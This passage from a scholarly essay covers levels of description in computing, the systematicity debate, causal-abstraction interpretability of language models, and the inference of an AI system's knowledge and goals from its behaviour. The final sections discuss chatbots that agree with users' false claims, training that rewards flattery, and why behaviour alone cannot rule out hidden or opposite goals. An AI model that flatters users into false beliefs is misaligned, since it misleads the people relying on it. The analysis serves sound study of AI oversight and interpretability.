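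But the physics determines that the gate has two kinds of output and which inputs produce each. An observer who gets this wrong will make false predictions under either labelling, so only the labels are conventional. Newell's answer is therefore strongest for the wall, which lacks this structure. Like Pylyshyn's theory, it does not explain why a pattern of voltages should stand for the price of an item.

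### Knowledge only in the interpreter

Pineda keeps much of Newell's hierarchy but holds that its top level, the knowledge level, consists of human knowledge rather than anything in the machine. He also generalizes the symbol level to include other ways of computing, such as tables. A computer turns some strings into others, and people understand what the strings mean. A radio likewise handles signals without understanding them. In a brain, by contrast, the machine and the interpreter are the same individual.

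Pineda also writes that Newell thought the knowledge level could not be reduced to the symbol level. This is a mistake, since Newell gave every part of an agent a symbol-level counterpart.

Pineda's main argument is that computing would be an empty notion without interpretation, because we could call a stomach, a thermostat or the whole universe a computer. The answer to Searle's wall weakens this argument, because we can exclude most such things by asking what they would do with other inputs, whether or not anybody interprets them.

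Pineda's view also makes it hard to explain how an interpreter can be wrong about a machine. Suppose the shop's owner thinks the program subtracts postage. For an item that costs 10, he expects a total of 7, but the program prints 13. He has misunderstood something about the program, and his own interpretation can't be what makes him wrong. Pineda could say that the owner is wrong only about what the machine does, because it knows nothing. That follows if knowledge requires conscious understanding, but Newell used the word for something much weaker, which an observer can ascribe to a program whether or not it is conscious.

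Pineda then has to explain why the interpreter's own representations don't need another interpreter, which would start an infinite regress. He holds that representations in a conscious mind need no further interpretation. Their meaning would come from whatever kind of computing the brain does, but he concedes that science has no plausible account yet of how the brain produces consciousness.

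## Levels of description for neural networks

The shop's owner can correct a misunderstanding of his program by reading it, but nobody can do that with a language model, because its weights are only numbers. Newell put the symbol level directly below the knowledge level, so he would have expected to find symbols and a program somewhere between what the model knows and the multiplications its hardware performs. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether a trained network contains them.

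### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized the connectionists, who hoped to explain thinking with neural networks. Both sides agreed that the mind represents the world. For example, in one connectionist model of the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, some units stood for features of one view and some for features of the other. The two sides disagreed about whether mental representations have parts arranged in a structure, as sentences do.

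The argument starts from the fact that thoughts come in families. Anyone who can think that a bus hit a taxi can also think that a taxi hit a bus. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. Applied to the bus and the taxi, their reasoning runs as follows:

1. The ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think others with related content.
2. Structured symbols explain this. If the first thought consists of symbols for a bus, a taxi and hitting, arranged in a certain way, then a mind that can construct it already has everything it needs to construct the second.
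3. A network without such structure leaves it unexplained. The network could have a unit that stands for a bus hitting a taxi and no unit for the reverse.
4. A network therefore either stores and processes structured symbols, in which case it only implements a symbol system, or it fails to explain how people think.

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks that implement symbols. Both sides accepted that an engineer can build any computing machine, including a Turing machine, from simple network units. But such a network would be at the same level of description as gates and registers, so a psychologist could mostly ignore it, as a programmer ignores gates.

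The second step is overstated, because a programmer can easily write a symbolic program that accepts "the bus hit the taxi" and rejects "the taxi hit the bus". Structured symbols make systematicity possible, but something else has to guarantee it. In a network, training might do this. A large body of text contains many sentences about vehicles hitting one another, and a network with a limited number of units will predict them better if it handles "bus" and "taxi" in much the same way. Both theories therefore need an extra assumption, though symbols make the explanation easier to state.

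The word "only" in the last step is also too dismissive. Pylyshyn's own example of the calculator whose last digit is off by one shows that the way a machine implements its program can explain errors that the program doesn't.

### Symbols as an approximation

Paul Smolensky, an American cognitive scientist, rejected both options. In an article published the same year, he proposed that the exact laws of this kind of thinking apply to the activations of many units, and that a description using symbols and rules only approximates those laws. He compared this to the relation between Newton's mechanics and quantum mechanics. Newton's laws predict the path of a ball very well, but they are not the exact laws for the particles that make up the ball. A network typically has what Smolensky called "a large number of sub-symbols" where a symbolic theory has one symbol.

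Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, contrasts how symbolic programs and neural networks represent coffee. A symbolic program uses the same symbol for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" and in "a cup of coffee". In a network, the two phrases are likely to produce somewhat different patterns of activation for coffee. The network would then have no single pattern that serves as its symbol for coffee, only a family of similar patterns.

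Fodor and Pylyshyn replied to Smolensky that dividing concepts into smaller features was not new. Symbolic theories of speech sounds, vision and word meaning had done so for years, so the existence of such features doesn't favour either side. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the claim about approximation. Newell also thought that levels were approximate, but the exceptions he described came from faults, such as a flipped digit in a register. On Smolensky's account, the exceptions occur while the network is working normally, and a theory stated in symbols cannot predict when they will occur.

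Fodor and Pylyshyn had a better reply to Smolensky's suggestion that a river is not a cognitive system only because it can't satisfy a large range of goals under a large range of conditions. They objected that we can attribute as many goals to a river as we like. If its goal is to reach the sea, it first has the goal of getting halfway there, then half of the remaining distance, and so on. They argued that people differ from rivers because states that represent people's goals help to cause what they do, and a river has no such states.

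### How systematic are language models?

A system that applies a rule to structured symbols should apply it equally well whatever the symbols stand for. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) brings together several relevant tests of language models. In one, researchers asked GPT-4 to decode messages written in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% of the time when the answer was an improbable string of words, although the decoding steps are the same.

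Language models also tend to accept an argument as valid when its conclusion is believable, although validity depends only on the argument's form. Models that process images as well as text make a similar mistake with objects. A model shown a red square and a blue circle, for example, may report a red circle. These errors become more common when the objects share more features.

The results seem to be evidence against systematicity in networks, but people make the same mistakes. People are also more likely to accept arguments with believable conclusions, and they mix up colours and shapes in some visual memory tests. Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that people have the underlying ability but sometimes fail to use it, and a defender of networks can then say the same about GPT-4.

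OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, so these percentages are a poor guide to the far more capable models of 2026. Higher scores would still not settle the main question of whether a network uses structured symbols, because it could decode every message correctly with or without them. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

### One cause for many answers

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies described a way for a system to know a rule without storing it explicitly. Budding places this kind of knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity. A system has *explicit* knowledge of a rule if it stores and consults the rule, as MYCIN did. It merely *conforms* to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule. Conformity is easy to achieve. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly may conform equally well to "pointed ears mean a cat" and to "slit pupils mean a cat".

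*Tacit* knowledge, in Davies's sense, requires one inner state or mechanism to be the common cause of all the behaviour that the rule describes. (Pylyshyn used "tacit" more loosely.)

In Budding's example, a small network completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". It answers "Paris" to both "The Eiffel Tower is the main tourist attraction in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to the city of". Such a network could have a separate route to an answer for every sentence, or it could send all sentences about the Eiffel Tower through a single mechanism. Both designs give the same answers. But if a researcher alters the single mechanism so that it produces "Berlin", the answers to all the sentences about the tower change, whereas altering one of the separate routes changes one answer. The shop's program and its list of totals differed in the same way.

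Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge:

- *Semantic description*: we can describe the system's inputs and outputs as being about something, such as a tower and a city.
- *Causal systematicity*: inputs that are alike in meaning lead to their outputs through a common inner cause.
- *Syntactic structure*: those inputs share some physical property that brings them to the common cause. For example, one unit might be active whenever a sentence mentions the Eiffel Tower.

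He concluded that networks whose representations are spread over many units fail the last condition, for the reason Smolensky had identified. If "coffee" has no fixed pattern of activation, sentences about coffee have no shared property that would engage the same mechanism each time.

Budding argues that language models meet a weaker version of this condition, and that the weaker version is enough. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Real embeddings are long, but suppose they had only two numbers, with "bus" at (0.9, 0.1), "tram" at (0.8, 0.2) and "violin" at (0.1, 0.9). Then "bus" would be 0.14 from "tram" and 1.13 from "violin". Because inputs with similar meanings start close together, the network is more likely to process them in the same way.

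But closeness doesn't guarantee this. A thermostat can respond differently to 19.9 and 20.1 degrees although they are close, and a unit in a network can likewise respond to "bus" and not to "tram". Closeness can't replace Davies's condition without separate evidence that similar inputs have a common cause.

Budding takes that evidence from experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022 on language models including GPT-J. They disrupted a model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring activations in certain parts of the middle layers had the largest effect. They then calculated a small change to the weights in one of these parts, designed to make the model associate the Eiffel Tower with Rome. After edits of this kind, the model usually gave the new answer to reworded sentences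 too, and its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. After another edit, which changed the tower's location to Berlin, the model produced text saying that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate.

This is roughly what we would expect if the researchers had changed a common cause. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, however. Some edits failed to carry over to rewordings, and some affected unrelated answers. Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023 and found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places the first method had picked out. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the fact was stored where the researchers made the change, because a change elsewhere on the path from question to answer can also alter the answer. A fact may also be spread over several layers, and the same units may contribute to many facts.

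Under Davies's conditions, some very simple devices also have tacit knowledge. The robot with the wired bumper has one wire that causes it to back away from chairs, walls and people. If we describe a pressed bumper as registering an obstacle, the robot has tacit knowledge about obstacles. Some philosophers doubt that such a state counts as knowledge, because a person can use a belief for many purposes while tacit knowledge operates only in special circumstances. This doubt does not arise for Newell's definition, which depends only on prediction. But Davies's standard is stricter than Newell's in one respect, because two systems that always behave alike can differ in what they tacitly know.

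### Swapping one sum for another

Causal abstraction is a more exact test of what goes on inside a network. Researchers first write down a high-level model, a short series of steps the network might be following. They match each variable in the model to some part of the network. Then they check whether changing that part has the same effect as changing the variable.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. The hypothesis is that it first computes the inner sum *s* = *a* + *b* and then computes *s* + *c*. Giving the right total is no evidence for this, since the network could add the numbers in any order. So the researchers take two inputs, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), and work out what the high-level model would do with the first input if its inner sum came from the second:

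| | Input (1, 2, 3) | Input (4, 5, 6) | Input (1, 2, 3) with the inner sum from (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner sum *s* | 1 + 2 = 3 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 |
| Third number *c* | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Output | 6 | 15 | 9 + 3 = 12 |

They then do the same to the network. They run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations they think encode the inner sum. They run it again on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite those activations with the recorded ones and let the network finish. If the hypothesis is right, the output is 12. The network would not normally give this answer to either input, so an output of 12 is good evidence that the network uses those activations as the inner sum. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention.

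One swap is not enough to establish the match. Suppose one unit in a network holds *a*, another holds *b* + *c*, and the output adds the two. An analyst who mistakes the second unit for the inner sum will swap 11 in for 5 and get 1 + 11 = 12, which matches the prediction by coincidence. If the other input is (4, 5, 8), the high-level model still predicts 12, but the network gives 1 + 13 = 14. The outputs have to agree for every pair of inputs. If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so for larger problems researchers test a sample.

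Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the general requirement. Let L be the network, H the high-level model and *i* an intervention on the network. One translation, τ, turns states of the network into states of the model, and another, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the model. The match is exact if, for every intervention that ω covers,

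τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H with intervention ω(*i*)).

In other words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and run the model. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone doesn't establish where in the network each variable is. Researchers therefore often also require each variable to have its own block of units. One variable can take up several units. In a small network that Geiger, Harding and Icard describe, two units together register whether two inputs match. Both units output 0 if the inputs are the same, and one of them outputs 1 if one input is 1 and the other is 0.

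Newell required that a level be defined in terms of the level below and that the two descriptions agree. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise for networks, at least for the step from activations to something like a program. It also answers the objection from Searle's wall, because the labels on the wall imply nothing about what would have happened with another price. It provides better evidence than a probe, a small classifier trained to read a quantity from the activations, because a probe can detect information that the network never uses.

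### Does training produce symbolic structure?

Geiger and colleagues applied the test in 2021 to two networks trained to judge how pairs of sentences are related. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The answer depends on how "every", "no" and "angry" combine with the other words, so the task requires the kind of structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. On new examples, a network based on the language model BERT was right about 88% of the time, and a weaker network about 46%. The high-level model combined the words phrase by phrase in a branching structure. Under interchange interventions, the BERT network partly matched this model, while the weaker one showed no sign of matching it. Training can therefore give a network some of the structure of a symbolic procedure that nobody programmed into it.

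The match is often only partial. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10, *a*, *b* and *c*, until it made no mistakes. Through the fourth of its twelve layers, interventions could still change each number separately. By the eleventh layer, only the total was left. In between, "add *a* and *b*, then *c*" fitted better than the other two orders, probably because GPT-2 can use *a* when it processes *b* but cannot yet use *c*. But none of the three orders fitted all the inputs.

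Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the network represents different quantities for different inputs. They proposed combining several high-level models, each covering the inputs it fits, and leaving the network's inner steps unexplained for some inputs. This improves accuracy, but accuracy tends to fall as the combined model explains more inputs.

The result fits Smolensky's view better than Fodor and Pylyshyn's. A symbolic description of the network's middle layers is only approximately true, even though the network adds perfectly and nothing in it has malfunctioned. The result comes from one small model on a very simple task, so it doesn't show that larger models work the same way.

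### When every algorithm fits

In the simplest examples, the inner sum has units of its own. Trained networks often spread a quantity over many units. Suppose a network has two units with the values

*u* = 2*s* + 3*c* and *v* = *s* + 2*c*,

and its output is *u* − *v*, which equals *s* + *c*. For (1, 2, 3), *u* is 15 and *v* is 9. For (4, 5, 6), they are 36 and 21. Swapping *u* alone gives 36 − 9 = 27, and swapping *v* alone gives 15 − 21 = −6, so neither unit is the inner sum. But an analyst can recover the sum from both, since *s* = 2*u* − 3*v* and *c* = 2*v* − *u*. She translates the first input's activations into *s* = 3 and *c* = 3, replaces the first 3 with 9, and translates back to *u* = 27 and *v* = 15. The output is then 27 − 15 = 12, as the high-level model predicts.

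*Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines a general procedure that translates the activations into new variables, makes the swap and translates back. In practice nobody knows the right translation beforehand, so researchers train one so that the swap produces the outputs that the high-level model predicts. They must then decide how complicated a translation to allow.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible translation is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. They assumed that the possible inputs can be listed, though the list may be infinite. They also assumed that each layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart and can lead to every possible output, and that the network has enough units, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.

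The reason is easiest to see in the adding network, where the activations differ for every input. A complicated enough translation can therefore work like a giant look-up table that contains, for each swap, activations that make the network print whatever the algorithm requires. The translation will behave as if the network had computed *a* + *b*, even if it never did. The algorithm is then in the translation rather than in the network, much as the sum was in the labels on Searle's wall.

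Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a good language model completes with "Juana". Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. They used a small neural network as the translation. With it, even untrained language models with random weights, which could not do the task, matched the algorithm in 100% of swaps. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

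The most common way to restrict the translation is to allow only linear ones, which multiply the activations by fixed numbers and add the results, as in the example with *u* and *v*. With linear translations, the match on the largest language model improved roughly in step with the model's own performance during training, as we would hope. But this restriction assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they sometimes don't. Another option is to weigh the accuracy of the match against the complexity of the translation, but nobody has found a principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies.

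A third restriction requires the translation to work on cases unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on one set of names and tested it on another, it did badly. This restriction is the most convincing of the three, because it is the one we already apply to descriptions of people. Clara's neighbour shows that he understands her by predicting what she will do on a new morning, and a translation fitted to each past case separately can't do that. Geiger and colleagues likewise think that the question of which translations to allow is best studied together with generalization and prediction.

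Requiring the translation to be linear is not a sufficient safeguard. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding one unit to a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". The unit registers whether the subject of the sentence is a man or a woman, but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect what the model does. A linear translation can still combine this unit with the part of the model that controls "is" and "are". Interventions will then suggest that the model uses "is" for a man and "are" for a woman, a rule it never follows.

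An analyst can make the same mistake with an adding network. Suppose one unit adds all three numbers in a single step and sends the total to the output, while another unit holds a copy of *c* and has no outgoing connections. The analyst defines the inner sum as the first unit minus the second. For (1, 2, 3) this is 6 − 3 = 3, and for (4, 5, 6) it is 15 − 6 = 9. If she runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but sets the inner sum to 9 and leaves the second unit at 3, the first unit becomes 9 + 3 = 12, and so does the output. The test succeeds for every pair of inputs, although the network never adds *a* and *b* on the way to its answer. She could discover the problem by changing only the second unit and seeing that the output stays the same.

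Such spurious matches also occur in trained models, not only in invented networks. The 2026 study found them in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Sutter and colleagues conclude that a faithful description must match the network under intervention, but that a match is not enough to show that a description is faithful. A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one, as with Pylyshyn's test for fixed mechanisms.

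### Matching methods to levels

Many questions about language models don't require anyone to find an algorithm in the weights. Ku and colleagues sort the available methods by Marr's three levels. The table gives the methods they suggest and one finding at each level:

| Level | Methods | A finding |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Work out what the training task favours; compare answers with an ideal solution | GPT-4 counted the letters in a list far better when the answer was a common number |
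| Algorithmic | Study errors, similarity judgments and word associations | GPT-3 judged musical tones an octave apart to be especially similar |
| Implementational | Record activations and intervene on them | Researchers found components that help a model continue a pattern in its input |

Language models are trained to predict the next word, so researchers expected them to do better when the right answer was a common piece of text, even where that shouldn't matter. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time for lists of 30 and 17% of the time for lists of 29, probably because people write "30" more often than "29". Someone who knew only the instruction to count would have had no reason to expect this difference.

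For the musical tones, researchers asked GPT-3 to rate how similar pairs of tones were. Its ratings fell as the tones moved further apart and rose again at an octave, as people's ratings do. Plotted in three dimensions, both sets of ratings form a rising spiral that makes one turn per octave. The model was trained on text and never on sound. The result is good evidence that the model has information about pitch, but weaker evidence about the form of that information, because a model trained on enough text about octaves might give the same ratings whatever its internal states were like. Pylyshyn had the same worry about studies in which people scan imagined maps.

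At the lowest level, researchers replace activations at chosen places and see what changes. They used this method to identify induction heads, components that help a model learn from examples in its prompt. Ku and colleagues class this work as implementational, but it also shows what steps the model follows. They acknowledge that the algorithmic and implementational levels are not clearly separate in neural networks. Causal abstraction also involves both levels, because it tests a claim about an algorithm by intervening on activations.

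Ku and colleagues cite *The Knowledge Level* for the distinction between an algorithm and the architecture that runs it, but their scheme has no separate level for what a model knows and wants. The computational level comes closest, but it starts from the task that engineers trained the model to do. That task helped set the model's weights, but it may not be the model's goal, just as a pupil who has learned arithmetic may not have the goal of passing the arithmetic test. Newell's observer would instead infer the model's goals from its behavior.

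## Inferring an AI system's knowledge and goals from its behaviour

Most chatbot users are in the position of Newell's observer. They see the chatbot's answers but can't trace how its weights produce them. Suppose Clara tells a chatbot that she thinks Tanzania is directly south of Rwanda and asks whether she is right. It says yes, but Burundi is to the south and Tanzania is to the east.

### One wrong answer, three explanations

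A chatbot that answers a question wrongly may lack the relevant fact. It may have encoded the fact but be unable to retrieve it, which Newell would call a failure of access. Or it may have the fact but serve another goal, such as agreeing with whoever is asking. Its training makes that goal plausible, because developers usually adjust a chatbot's weights towards answers that human raters prefer, and many people like to hear that they are right. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes the resulting model as producing likely words that users and raters would approve of.

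A single "yes" fits all three explanations, but they predict different answers to further questions:

| What Clara does next | It lacks the fact | It fails to reach the fact | Its goal is to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again without giving an opinion | Wrong, or right by luck | Right in some wordings | Right |
| Gives her opinion, but has it reason in writing before answering | No better | Often better | Still agrees |
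| Mentions a holiday in Tanzania, but gives no opinion | Wrong, or right by luck | Perhaps wrong, if the word itself misleads it | Right |

Rwanda has only four neighbours, so a right answer could be luck. Repeating the question is a poor check, because the chatbot may make the same lucky guess every time. Clara can instead ask which neighbour lies in each direction. There are 24 ways to match four countries with four directions, so a chatbot that guesses has only a 1 in 24 chance of getting them all right.

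These tests work because Clara has a particular rival goal in mind. A chatbot whose goal was to appear ignorant of geography would fail all of them, just as it would if it lacked the fact. She could devise a test for that goal too, but then somebody could propose another goal under which the chatbot would also fail that test.

### Why more behaviour does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the difficulty is general. They were writing about AI programs that try to infer what people want by watching them, but the proof applies equally to people watching an AI program.

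It uses three ideas. A *policy*, π, specifies what the agent does in every situation. A *reward function*, R, represents the agent's goals by giving each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A *planner*, p, takes a reward function and produces a policy. It represents how the agent gets from goals to actions, including whatever makes the agent more or less rational, such as its biases and forgetfulness. A planner and a reward function together explain the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π.

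Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy and can therefore predict everything it will do. Even so, for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π.

A small case shows how this affects Clara. Suppose the chatbot can answer only "Burundi" or "Tanzania", and that only two situations ever arise. If she gives no opinion, it answers "Burundi". If she suggests Tanzania, it answers "Tanzania". Here are four explanations, with the scores for Burundi and Tanzania in that order:

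| Goal | Scores if she gives no opinion | Scores if she suggests Tanzania | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Picks the higher score, but the lower one if she has suggested an answer |
| Agree with her, or tell the truth if she has no opinion | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Always picks the higher score |
| The exact opposite of agreeing or telling the truth | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Always picks the lower score |
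| None | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Follows a fixed rule and ignores the scores |

The chatbot is honest but easily misled under the first explanation, a competent flatterer under the second, hostile and hopelessly incompetent under the third, and without any goals under the fourth. All four explanations lead to the same two answers, so Clara cannot tell them apart by asking questions.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the flatterer, its hostile counterpart or the chatbot without goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. These three explanations need little more than the policy and a few lines of code. (The flatterer's scores are 1 for whatever the chatbot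 does and 0 for anything else.) Explanations built in these ways are therefore among the simplest available for any policy.

Simplicity also has trouble telling a goal from its opposite. Take any explanation, reverse all the scores, and use a planner that reverses them back before it acts. If −p is the planner that does this, then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

The reversed explanation fits equally well and is about as simple, because it adds only two minus signs.

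Explanations that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ greatly in probability. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra binary digit in its program. Ten more digits make it about a thousand times less probable, so even a short piece of code for reversing scores could make the hostile chatbot much less probable. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and the proof assumes only a "reasonable" one. In some languages, the reversed version might be shorter. Penalizing the extra code also does nothing to rule out the chatbot with no goals.

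Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation a sensible person would choose is more complex than the silly ones. They point out that describing human irrationality takes a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of people's goals and biases has to include facts like these, and people disagree about what is rational. This makes the conjecture plausible for people, though a chatbot's biases might be easier to describe.

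*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay about the theorem, compares explanations that predict the same behaviour to two physical theories whose predictions are identical. We can use either theory, and which one is true makes no practical difference. The same holds for someone who only wants to predict the chatbot's answers. But a developer who wants to improve the chatbot needs to know which explanation is right, because they disagree about what would happen if she changed the planner. Making an honest chatbot harder to mislead would produce more true answers, while making a flatterer a better planner would produce better flattery.

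### Assumptions that restore an answer

Clara's neighbour could narrow down her goals by watching her because he had already assumed the principle of rationality, which specifies how her goals lead to actions. If we likewise assume that the chatbot always picks the higher score, only the flatterer remains in the table.

That assumption implies that the agent wanted every failure. Newell could avoid this by ascribing a false belief to the chatbot, saying that it wants to tell the truth but, after hearing Clara's opinion, "knows" that Tanzania is to the south. This is a reasonable description of a person who trusts Clara, but the observer now has to infer both the chatbot's beliefs and its goals from the same answers.

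Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra assumptions *normative* because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone cannot supply them. A common one is that agents are noisily rational, meaning they choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Suppose a true answer is worth 2 more to the chatbot than a false one. The odds of a true answer are then e² to 1, so it tells the truth about 88% of the time. An observer who knows that percentage can also infer the difference in value.

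Random slips cause no problem for this method, but systematic errors do. If the chatbot answers "Tanzania" nine times in ten whenever Clara suggests it, the odds are 9 to 1, and the formula implies that the chatbot values that answer about 2.2 more than the true one. The formula would give the same result for a chatbot that values the truth but is easily misled. So the assumption restores a definite conclusion, but that conclusion may be wrong.

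A more careful observer can study the planner on tasks where the goal is not in doubt. A developer could give the chatbot sums and puzzles for which agreeing, pleasing and telling the truth all favour the right answer, and record the kinds of mistake it makes. If it makes similar mistakes about Rwanda, they are probably not evidence of a hidden goal. This assumes that the chatbot works in much the same way on both kinds of task. The developer can also use what she knows about its training. Raters could easily have encouraged agreement, but they are unlikely to have encouraged a goal of promoting Tanzania.

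Looking at a system's mechanism may also help to infer its knowledge and goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has strong cards, but Bob is betting as though his are stronger, and she must call or fold. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him, has judged from his manner that he will win, and calls so that he wins more. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand. Someone who could read Alice's program might see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when they are high or when they are low. But this works only if the labels in the program mean what they seem to mean, and the activations of a neural network have no labels.

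People often agree about one another's goals, even though the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation. Those assumptions work reasonably well between people, but it's much less clear that they suit a system trained to predict text.

### Facts that come back in only one direction

Language models often get a fact right when asked about it one way and wrong when asked another way. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues trained language models on sentences about invented people, such as one naming a woman as the director of a film. The models could usually supply the description when given her name, but when given the description, they were no more likely to produce her name than a random one.

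GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time.

It would be odd to conclude that GPT-4 did not know who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. When Berglund and colleagues put an "A is B" sentence in the prompt, models could easily reverse it, so they were capable of the necessary reasoning. The failure looks more like the difficulty of finding a name from a number in a directory sorted by name. Training on "A is B" adjusts the weights so that A leads to B, but that adjustment need not make B lead to A.

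Later experiments support this explanation. Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained models on both ordinary text and text with the word order reversed but names kept intact, which largely removed the problem. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) found that models generally handled reversals better when the information was in the prompt than when they had learned it through further training. Adding written-out inferences to the training text also helped.

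A model that can reason in writing could also reach the answer by listing well-known actors, recalling each one's mother, and stopping at Mary Lee Pfeiffer, which is the slow search through the directory. By the programmers' standard that Newell described, a model that can do this has the knowledge, but one with the same weights may lack it if it must answer in one word. An observer who reports what a model knows therefore needs to say how much time and text it had.

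### Telling belief from knowledge

In other tests, the information is in the question itself. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) examined how language models handle statements about what people believe and know. They collected 500 true sentences on ten subjects and wrote a slightly altered, false version of each. One true sentence, for example, is that QR codes were invented in Japan, and the false version changes the country to the UK. They then put all 1,000 sentences into 13 kinds of question and gave the resulting 13,000 questions to each of 15 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

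One kind of question has the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The right answer is always yes, whether or not p is true. On average the models got 92.1% of these questions right when p was true, but only 54.4% when it was false. Random guessing among the three options (yes, no and undeterminable) would get about 33%. For instance, when a user said she believed that cracking her knuckles would give her arthritis, GPT-4o answered that it was undeterminable whether she believed it.

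Clara's three explanations apply here too. The models did much better, at 80.7%, when the belief belonged to James or Mary instead of the user, so their errors probably don't come from failing to grasp the difference between believing something and its being true. It is more likely that a false statement by the user distracts them from the question, or that their training has given them the goal of not endorsing users' mistakes. Suzgun and colleagues could help to separate these possibilities by telling the models that the question is only about the user's opinion.

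The journal version of the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models and finds the same pattern. Newer models were right about other people's false beliefs 95% of the time, but about the user's false beliefs only 62.6% of the time. DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, scored over 90% on the user's true beliefs but 14.4% on false ones. The second score is well below chance, which suggests that the model was consistently answering a different question, probably whether p was true. These models are no longer the most capable, so the percentages may not hold for their successors.

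Suzgun and colleagues also found that models did not reliably treat knowledge as requiring truth. In ordinary English, for example, James cannot know that QR codes come from the UK, because they don't. Newell deliberately does not require knowledge to be true, so a model could ignore that requirement and still have plenty of knowledge in his sense. The tests measure how well a model follows ordinary talk about beliefs, not whether it has beliefs itself. A small child has beliefs long before she could pass such a test.

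### Does a bare model know anything?

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, argues that we should be reluctant to describe language models in this way at all. He distinguishes the bare model from the system that contains it. The bare model calculates which words are likely to follow a piece of text. A simple chatbot adds software that manages the conversation and perhaps a hidden opening passage that presents the conversation as one with a knowledgeable assistant.

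In Shanahan's example, a person and a chatbot both answer that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The bare model inside the chatbot produces "Burundi" because that word is likely to come next. Shanahan holds that knowing which word is likely to come next is different from knowing where Burundi is. After "Twinkle, twinkle", the word "little" is very likely, but there is no fact about twinkling to know. People treat a sentence about Africa differently from a sentence about a hobbit in a novel, because only the first is about the real world, while the bare model handles both in the same way.

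Shanahan adds that a system counts as having beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in light of evidence from the world. The bare model has nothing outside its text to check its words against. He allows that it "encodes" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, and he does not object to people using "knows" as shorthand if nobody takes it literally.

The argument from word prediction is weaker than the argument from evidence. The shop's computer adds postage even though, at the circuit level, it only switches voltages. Predicting words may likewise be a lower-level description of a system that has geographical knowledge, because encoding where countries are is a good way to predict sentences about them. Shanahan considers this reply and answers that the mechanisms a bare model acquires, whatever they are, cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth, because the model cannot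 compare its words with anything. His case therefore rests on the model's lack of contact with the world.

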